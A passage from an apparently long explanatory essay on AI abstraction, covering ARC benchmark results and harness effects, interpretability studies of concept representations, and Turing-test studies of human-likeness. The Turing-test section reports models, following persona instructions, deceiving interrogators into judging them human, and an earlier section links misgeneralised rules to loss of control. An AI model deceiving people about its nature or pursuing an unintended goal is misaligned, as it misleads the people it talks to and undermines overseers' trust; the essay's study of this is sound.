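On text, o3 did slightly better than people. The team then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, rules that fitted the demonstrations in some unintended way, and rules that didn't fit. One member classified each rule and another checked it. To test the method, four of them classified 192 rules separately, and any two agreed about 85% of the time.

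When the models had text input and access to Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people. In one task, for example, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude got it right with a different rule, which was to find the rarest colours, put their numbers in order and take the second smallest. In general, people wrote about objects and shapes, while the models wrote more about cells, rows, columns and values.

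When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy instead understated the models' ability to abstract. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but got only 29.2% of the grids right, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% right. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Much of their trouble was therefore with seeing the puzzle and drawing the answer.

The rule a model states may not be the one it used to reach its answer. The team checked this as far as it could and found that the model's grid followed the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases it examined, so the stated rules are a reasonable but imperfect guide to how the model reached its answers.

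The comparison with people has bigger gaps. The 2023 study collected no rules from people who got a grid wrong, and the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind correct human answers. Excluding the unclassified rules raises the human share of unintended or wrong rules from about 7% to about 9%. Nobody has tested people on the text version either. Someone looking at rows of digits might well sort them, so part of the difference between people and models may be due to the format. The researchers accept this, but reply that they are disputing whether a high score on text shows human-like abstraction. Even if people took the same shortcuts, they argue, the score wouldn't show that the solver had used the intended concept.

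An unintended rule can still be abstract. Sorting shapes by size is one way to find structure that the demonstrations share, and the puzzles, like Hofstadter's letter strings, allow more than one reading. The models could also usually find the intended reading. Across all its text runs, o3 stated it at least once for 412 of the 480 tasks. But in practice, a rule about colour numbers will probably fail when the numbers change, whereas "remove the top and bottom objects" will not.

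All three models date from 2025. The same team's newest evidence of this kind is preliminary. The team took the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, but changed nothing else. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to about 65% on the first set, and from about 23% to about 15% on the second. Some of the drop might come from the way a model splits punctuation into units of text, but the most likely explanation is that training had made the model too dependent on the usual digits, although it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them.

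### Five uses of the same rule

By 2026 the best models had nearly reached the maximum on ARC-AGI-1. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked whether a model that solves a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. Someone who understands the top-and-bottom rule should be able to do more than complete one grid. They tested five further uses:

1. Write a program that carries out the rule on any suitable grid.
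2. Look at five new pairs of grids and say which ones follow the rule.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

They ran five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new puzzles of their own, mostly at low reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved in the usual way, by completing a grid, and the percentage on which it passed all five further tests.

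| Model | Public puzzles, usual test | Public puzzles, all five | New puzzles, usual test | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

A model's score on the usual test was a poor guide to its results on the other tests. Kimi scored lowest on the usual test with the public puzzles, but it passed all five tests on nearly twice as many puzzles as MiniMax.

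The scores of 1% to 8% are much weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they seem, because a solver has to pass all five tests. One who passes each test 90% of the time, independently, will pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger and colleagues measured this effect on 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had already passed every test once. GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests again, and in 20.2% when given the same kind of test five times. Most of these failures therefore seem to come from unreliability, and only a small part from being able to use a rule in one way but not another.

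Each test also took place in a fresh conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again every time, while a person answering five questions in a row could reuse the first answer. There is no proper human baseline either, because the researchers didn't measure how many people would pass all five tests. They showed each new puzzle to a few colleagues and kept it if at least one completed the grid correctly.

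Better evidence for a real gap comes from cases where a model had already written a good program. On the public puzzles, there were 639 cases in which GPT-5.4 wrote a program that handled all of a puzzle's own examples and also tried to make up a new pair. In 113 of those cases, about 18%, the new pair broke the rule. A person who could write the program would presumably make this mistake less often, though nobody has checked.

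### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so it is closer to Chollet's idea of efficiency than a count of puzzles solved would be.

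About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch. ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. It also reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it. A typical person would not complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low human figure, but anyone can check it against the logs.

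Early scores were very low. GPT-5.5 got 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness caused much of the problem. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when its reasoning was kept and long records were summarised instead of cut.

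ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in September 2026, using two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that ARC Prize has not published:

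| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in their columns. The same model earned both on the same games, and the difference comes mostly from memory. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with the adapter, even the setting with no reasoning effort beat the best Standard result by 34 points.

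The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. On that measure, the score rose from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes the two harnesses. For comparing Astra with people, though, the adapter seems fairer to me than it may sound, since the human players could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

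With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. In its notes, Astra recorded the objects, their positions and the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own, which it used to plan several moves ahead. Replacing a screen of coloured cells with a few rules is abstraction in the sense that matters here, whether or not a person would do it the same way.

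The comparison of actions covers only experience within the game. It leaves out a model's training, which may have included many similar games. Under Chollet's definition, that experience should count too, but outsiders can't measure it.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents 99.9% as reaching the test's ceiling. ARC Prize agrees that Astra is a large advance but does not conclude that it is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Much of what people do has none of these properties. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses. Because the score with one of them is already 99.9%, researchers can learn little more from the present games about models run with that harness.

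### Research mathematics

Mathematics is a useful second test because it requires abstraction and its difficulty doesn't come from an unfamiliar game format. The research institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a collection of hard math problems whose hardest level is Tier 4. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, as reported by OpenAI.

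The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Astra took a corrected version of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all the problems. Those errors could explain only part of so large a rise, though. Unlike with ARC, the relevant human comparison is with specialists, because most people couldn't start on these problems.

An unsolved problem is a better safeguard against memorised answers, but only if it really is unsolved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten that the site listed as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful, but it hadn't worked them out itself.

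Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed answer, the most ambitious claim of the year. According to AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language that a computer program can check line by line. This check is strong evidence that each step follows from the last, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. On 10 September the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny.

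If the result holds up, it will be hard to explain as recall, though it would be evidence about the internal model, not Astra. OpenAI also credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. That model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 at the time, so a low score on one test may not show a general lack of abstraction.

### What a high score can establish

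In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was relying on the questioner's small, unconscious movements to know when to stop. Mitchell uses the story as a warning about AI in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and should borrow from psychologists who study babies and animals, neither of whom can explain what they are doing.

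Pfungst tested the horse by changing the conditions until one explanation failed. Models can be tested the same way, without examining their internals. If a model scores well on puzzles that really are new, simple recall is an unlikely explanation. If it still scores well when the symbols are changed, it probably doesn't depend on the usual ones. The case for general competence grows stronger as tests rule out other explanations. On present evidence, the best models can find and use abstract rules they haven't seen before, but they do so less reliably than their headline scores suggest, and they don't always choose the rules that people would.

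A high score can't establish that a model thinks as people do, because different rules can give the same answers. Unintended rules also bear on the risk of losing control. The agent that learned to go to the coin's usual place, rather than to the coin, did well in training because its rule had so far given the same results as the intended one. Claude got the middle colour right for the same reason.

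## Studies of abstract concepts inside models

A language model computes with numbers, and anyone who has its weights can record every number it computes. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers who study abstraction inside models look for patterns in the numbers computed between the input and these probabilities, which are called the model's activity.

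### Reading a representation and changing it

Researchers can read a representation by training a probe, a small program that predicts some property of the text from the model's activity, or by comparing that activity, recorded as vectors, across many prompts. If prompts about opposites produce similar vectors in English and in French, and prompts about categories produce different ones, the vectors carry information about the concept of an opposite.

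Neither technique shows that the model uses this information. A car's speedometer shows the car's speed, but pushing the needle back doesn't slow the car down. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) add in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that a probe may be able to recover several descriptions of a situation from the same activity, but doesn't show which of them the model relies on.

To test whether a pattern of activity helps to produce a model's answer, researchers have to change the activity while the model is running. They can copy activity from one prompt into another (patching), switch off a component (ablation), or add a vector that pushes the model towards a concept (steering). If the answer changes as predicted, the pattern helps to produce it. The prediction matters because damage to almost any part of a network can cause wrong answers. A change that has no effect is harder to interpret,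 because another part of the network may have compensated for it.

### Turning words into variables

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used both methods on Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt gave two complete examples of a pattern and one unfinished example, like this:

- lamp, river, lamp
- stone, music, stone
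- spoon, cloud, ?

The answer is "spoon", because the third word repeats the first. In other prompts the third word repeated the second. The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on which words usually go together. It got 95% of the answers right. Yang and colleagues found three sets of attention heads that do the work in order:

1. In the early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the third word of each complete example with the two words before it. They pass on which position it matches and mostly drop the word itself. The position then works like a variable in algebra.
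2. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back at the ends of the complete examples and predict which variable should come next.
3. In the late layers, "retrieval heads" look up the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

Yang and colleagues used patching to test whether the heads carried a variable (which position to repeat) or a specific word. Suppose one prompt ends with "spoon, cloud, ?" and should repeat the first word, while another ends with "cloud, spoon, ?" and should repeat the second. The answer to both is "spoon". The researchers copied the heads' activity from the second prompt into the first. If the heads carried the word "spoon", this should have made no difference. If they carried the variable, the model should have moved towards "cloud", which is wrong for both prompts. Patching the early and middle heads had this effect.

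Ablation gave a matching result. When the team switched off the heads that had scored highest in the patching test, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off low-scoring heads in the same layers had the same effect only when nearly all of them were removed.

This is strong evidence that the model used a variable, though an imperfect one, because the early and middle heads also kept some information about the particular words. The task involves only one relation, sameness, but the words are arbitrary and nobody designed the network to handle variables. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on the task also developed symbol abstraction heads. Lake and Baroni had shown that an ordinary network can recombine concepts, and these studies show part of how a network might do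 it. They also fit the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, in which the network succeeds by implementing symbols.

### Where concept vectors stop generalising

A concept should stay the same when the form of the question changes. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this on two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models examples of opposites, categories and translations, both as open questions in different languages and as multiple-choice questions.

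Earlier researchers had found "function vectors", which are sums of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect the answer. Adding the function vector for opposites to the prompt "fast:" can make a model answer "slow". Opiełka and colleagues found that these vectors also depended on the form of the question. The vectors for multiple-choice questions about opposites were close to those for multiple-choice questions about categories, and far from those for open questions about opposites.

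They then searched for heads whose activity was similar whenever the concept was the same, and added the outputs of the best three to make a "concept vector". On a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, the average similarity was 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. The model sometimes had the right concept vector but still gave the wrong answer.

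The method failed for "previous" and "next". The larger model correctly answered 98% of questions asking for the next day, month or letter, and 62% of puzzles asking for the item just before or after a marker in a jumbled row. Yet the team found no heads that treated "next" as the same concept in both tasks. The best head's activity had a correlation of only 0.16 with the concept, compared with 0.75 for concepts such as opposites.

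This may help explain why models had trouble with letter strings. On 20 such problems with the ordinary alphabet, the larger model got 35% right. With two letters out of place it got 10%, and with ten or more it got none. A model with a single concept of "next" could apply it to any order it was shown. But the team looked only for simple, linear patterns, so the models may have represented "next" in a form the method can't detect.

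A follow-up paper, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), compared the two kinds of vector across seven concepts and four models, two from the Llama family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family. It ranked the heads once by their effect on the answer and once by how consistently they encoded the concept. The top 20 heads in the two rankings had at most one head in common in three of the models, and four in the other model.

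One experiment shows what this means in practice. The team mixed examples of English opposites with examples of translation into French, then gave the larger Llama model the word "salty". Left alone, it gave "sweet" a probability of 2% and leaned towards a French translation. They then added vectors for the concept of an opposite, taken from different kinds of question. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points:

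| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", as in French *sucré*, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector encoded both the concept and the form of the question, while the concept vector encoded mostly the concept. But the concept vector could only strengthen an idea already in the prompt, so it had little effect when the prompt had no examples of opposites.

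Yang and colleagues found that their symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors. So the heads that handle variables well in the three-word task might also depend on the form of the question. Their experiment used only one form, so it can't show whether they do.

### Shared languages and unspoken steps

Anthropic has looked for concepts in much larger commercial models. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built a simplified copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku from about 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that people can often interpret. They traced how the features affected one another in the copy, then changed the features in the original model to check their findings.

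When Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This shows that the model used an intermediate step and had not just learned to link Dallas with Austin. Researchers also gave Claude the same question in three languages. It used some features specific to each language and some shared across languages, with more sharing than in a smaller model. However, the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, and people needed hours to analyze each short prompt.

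Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a faster method for newer Claude models. It finds concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. At each layer they calculated how a tiny change in the vector would affect the model's final vector, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

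- h is the vector at the layer under study.
- h_final is the vector after the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one.
- J is a table of numbers that converts a change in h into the average change it causes in h_final.

Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens. It also gives each word a direction in the space of vectors, so they can swap one concept for another without changing the rest of the vector.

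Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens before the answer did, although neither the question nor the answer contained it. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". Random swaps on 50 questions of this kind produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the concept to find the answer, and that the swap did not work merely because the direction for "spider" contained a little of the answer "8".

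An experiment with a Chinese prompt gave better evidence for concepts shared across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model gave the Chinese word for "big", and the English word "big" appeared in the lens. Replacing English "big" and "bigger" with "long" and "longer" inside the model changed its answer to the Chinese word for "long".

To see whether different tasks use the same representation, the team replaced "France" with "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent. The same change produced the right new answer in every case. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. Swaps between countries were the most reliable. Swaps between numbers often failed, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

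These representations accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and plenty of the model's work didn't depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these representations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was readable in the representations in both cases, so reading them alone would have suggested the model used it for both tasks.

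With the strongest of these representations suppressed at every position, the model could still classify sentences and answer many factual questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero under the heaviest suppression. Its accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps. That fits the success of reasoning models, which can keep intermediate results in the text they write.

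Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments without Anthropic's weights. But the method also works on open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it would miss an abstract rule that takes a sentence to express, such as most of the rules in ARC.

### ConceptARC-100

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules. They generated 1,600 new grid puzzles, called ConceptARC-100, with 100 for each of the 16 concepts in the ConceptARC study of models' stated rules. Each puzzle combines a layout, a selector that picks some of the objects, and an action. For example, a puzzle might have a layout of a hollow rectangle with small markers in and around it, a selector that picks the markers inside, and an action that turns them green. If the selector instead picks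 objects above a reference object, the puzzle becomes one about "above and below".

Every puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids. The team checked them all by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent annotator identified the intended concept in 96.75% of cases.

Eight open reasoning models attempted the puzzles in text form, three times each. Qwen3.5-27B had the best average accuracy, 63.48%, followed by Google's Gemma-4-31B with 58.00% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B with 45.41%. Qwen3.5-27B did well on "center" (83.27%) and "extend to boundary" (80.73%), but badly on "count" (33.30%), "same and different" (36.27%) and "order" (40.27%), which mostly require comparing or counting things.

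It solved at least one test grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. As with the five tests in *PotARCin*, requiring every answer to be right is a harsh standard, and there is no human baseline. Still, 23.17% is low for puzzles that each use one fixed rule throughout. Faulty puzzles can't explain much of the low score, because at least one model solved all ten grids in 68.88% of the puzzles.

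The team then recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity just after it had read the three examples. They compared each puzzle with two others, one with the same kind of action, such as recolouring, removing or moving, and one with a different kind. They then checked which of the two had produced more similar activity. At the layer where actions stood out most, the puzzle with the same action was the closer match 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 64.5% for puzzles that shared a concept, 62.5% for a layout and 57.7% for a selector. So the model grouped puzzles more by action than by a concept such as "inside and outside".

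The similar appearance of puzzles with the same action doesn't fully explain this. When the team compared only puzzles that looked similar, the figure fell from 73.4% to 71.6%, whereas measurements of the grids' appearance alone gave about 60%. But Mondorf and colleagues only measured the model's activity, and they say they haven't shown that the model relies on these groupings to solve the puzzles.

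### Why orderly representations don't guarantee reliable answers

The grouping is too coarse to solve a puzzle with. A model that has recognised "move something" still has to work out which objects to move, in which direction and how far, and then write every cell correctly. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better on concepts that concern selection (66.04%) than on those that concern actions (60.92%), so choosing the wrong objects can't be the whole explanation for the mistakes, even though the model's activity was least orderly for selectors.

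The measurements may also make the model look more orderly than it is on any one attempt. Mondorf and colleagues averaged its activity over eight different sets of examples for each puzzle to get a stable result. When the model attempts a puzzle, it gets only one set of three examples, which may not be enough to determine the rule. Results from a small network that the team trained on the puzzles support this idea. With three examples per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids for 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples, those figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%.

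A deeper reason, suggested by the concept-vector experiments, is that a model can recognise a concept and still answer by some less general method if the heads that encode the concept most consistently are largely different from those that drive the answer. Opiełka and colleagues propose that one set of heads may detect the concept while the other carries out the task, or that the concept heads may be a backup that ordinary tasks rarely need. Under either explanation, knowing which concepts a model encodes would be a poor way to predict its behaviour. Neither explanation has been tested on grid puzzles.

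### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can predict very accurately without having learned the underlying rule. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting suns, and it learned to predict their positions well, even in solar systems it had never seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, using the geometry of ellipses, before Isaac Newton explained them with a law of gravity that applied to much else.

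To test whether the model had learned something like Newton's law of gravitation, the team trained it a little further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. A model that had already learned such a law should need few examples to predict the other forces. This one predicted them badly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense. Different samples of solar systems also produced different formulas. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up that investigates the cause, reports that the failure persisted with a model the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and 20 billion tokens of data.

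Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness with the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves tended to generalise from which moves were legal next rather than from the full board position. Two different positions can allow the same moves, so this shortcut works for predicting a legal move but loses information that another task might need.

This result is consistent with the experiments on Llama and Claude. The orbit model was trained only to predict the next coordinates from earlier ones, which it could do without a law of gravity. Language models train on far more varied data, including physics textbooks, so they are more likely to develop concepts that work in many settings. But the result means that researchers can't infer an abstraction from good predictions and have to demonstrate each one separately.

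### How general the abstractions are

The most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed a representation and the model gave the answer they had predicted. These representations include variables for "same as the first word" and "same as the second word", relations such as opposites, and intermediate ideas such as Texas or a spider. They are abstractions in the sense used here because the same representation works for different words, and some also work across languages or for several questions about the same thing.

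None of these representations is fully general. The variables kept traces of particular words, the concept vectors changed somewhat with the form of the question, and many of the swaps between tasks failed. Researchers found no shared representation in two models from 2024 for "next", a concept that a child can apply to a new list. The groupings by operation in ConceptARC-100 cover a wide range of puzzles, but nobody has yet shown that they affect the answers.

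None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, which did so well on ARC-AGI-3. Its notes suggest that it can reduce an unfamiliar game to a few rules, but they don't show whether it does this with one general mechanism or a large collection of narrower ones. The difference would matter most in situations unlike those in its training, where narrower mechanisms are more likely to fail.

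## Comparisons of machine behaviour with human behaviour

A machine can resemble a person in its output, in its errors, or in the process that produces both. A child who adds 27 and 15 may forget to carry the one and get 32. A calculator gives the same output as a careful child but never makes this error. A program that sometimes skipped the carry would make the child's error without necessarily adding the way the child does. For language models, there is much better evidence that they resemble people in output than in errors or process.

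### Why training produces imitation

Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what a human writer wrote next. To continue an angry customer's complaint, for example, the model has to predict what an angry customer would probably write. A model that predicts well therefore has to learn how people complain, argue, hesitate and apologise. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) describe the result as a statistical imprint of human language in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. They add that the imprint is uneven because Western and English-language writing is overrepresented in the training data. A model may therefore resemble some groups of people more than others.

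Training on human ratings rewards answers that raters like to read, which aren't always the answers a person would write. For example, few people reply to a casual question with several tidy paragraphs. This training gives the model its usual persona, a polite and well-informed assistant, but the model can still produce other kinds of writing when prompted. Rewards from automatic checks favour whatever gets the right answer, whether or not it resembles human behaviour.

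### The three-party Turing test

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which witness was human. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

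Some earlier studies used an easier version of the Turing test, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. An interrogator in that version can call every witness human. When there are two witnesses, one human and one machine, the machine wins only if it seems more human than the real person.

Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with two sets of instructions. The basic instructions told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also described the game and some recent news. The persona instructions also told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers also tested OpenAI's older GPT-4o, with only the basic instructions, and the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. The table shows how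 often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators couldn't tell the difference, they would pick the machine as the human about half the time. The same would happen if they weren't paying attention, which is why the study included ELIZA. Interrogators usually identified ELIZA as a machine, so they were making some effort. Inattention also can't explain why they picked GPT-4.5 over a real person in 73% of games.

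Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new online participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Nobody has shown that a model would pass a test lasting several hours, or one with interrogators who had practised and received feedback.

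Other studies suggest that people find it hard to recognise machine-written text. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, although only 36 people completed the experiment. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants correctly told real online group discussions from generated ones 61% of the time. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people couldn't reliably distinguish news articles written by people from those written by models.

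### What a pass shows when the model has instructions to act human

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half, and it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen argue that its pass with the persona still counts, because every program needs some instructions and a developer could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt.

GPT-4.5 did pass the test, but it was following instructions to adopt a persona that the researchers had chosen after trying five prompts on seven models. The result shows that GPT-4.5 can convincingly play a human when someone has worked out which persona it should adopt, but not that it behaves like a human without such instructions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. The people in the test received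 no such instructions and might have done better with them.

The test also depends on what interrogators expect from people and from machines. Most of them made small talk. They tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and the reasons they gave for their choices were mostly about the witness's style and the flow of the conversation. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. One of the more accurate reasons for judging a witness human was that it didn't know something, so a model trained on most of the internet has to leave out much of the information it could give. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures human-likeness, although Turing meant it to measure intelligence.

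A model that passes the test has deceived people, and Bengio and colleagues list deception among the capabilities relevant to loss of control. But the models were following instructions to deceive. The test is therefore evidence that they can deceive people, and almost no evidence of whether they would do so unasked.

### Thirty-two traits that separate people from models

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, used the conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments to find out what reveals that a speaker is a machine. They removed games in which either conversation was shorter than 50 words, which left 557. In these, interrogators had identified the human 54.58% of the time, barely better than guessing. The interrogators' written reasons were inconsistent and often wrong, so the team asked language models to judge the games instead. GPT-5 was the most accurate, at 64.81%. The team grouped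 the reasons it gave into 32 traits, which are therefore based on a model's judgements rather than those of the human interrogators.

GPT-5 then rated each conversation on every trait from 1 to 5, and the team fitted a formula to predict whether the witness was human. With all 32 traits the formula was right 77.47% of the time. With the 16 most useful ones it was right 77.12% of the time. The shorter version is:

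score = A₁W₁ + A₂W₂ + … + A₁₆W₁₆ + b

- A is the rating for a trait.
- W is the trait's weight. A positive weight makes "human" more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.
- b is a constant, −2.662.

Some of the weights are:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | 1.37 |
| Makes small typos and uses uneven punctuation | 0.71 |
| Writes in lowercase | 0.47 |
| Sometimes shows impatience and ends the chat quickly | 0.26 |
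| Uses slang and abbreviations naturally | −0.22 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Makes niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

If the brevity rating rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, the score rises by about 2.75, which multiplies the odds that the witness is human by nearly 16.

Slang and idioms probably have negative weights, even though people use them, because many of the machine witnesses were playing a slangy young internet user and overdid it. Individual weights are also hard to interpret because the traits overlap. For example, someone who writes briefly and casually usually makes more typos too. Hasan and colleagues don't offer the weights as a universal measure, but the formula did work on 146 conversations from a separate study of communication about cancer. If one human and one machine conversation were picked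 at random from that set, the human one would have the higher score about 91% of the time.

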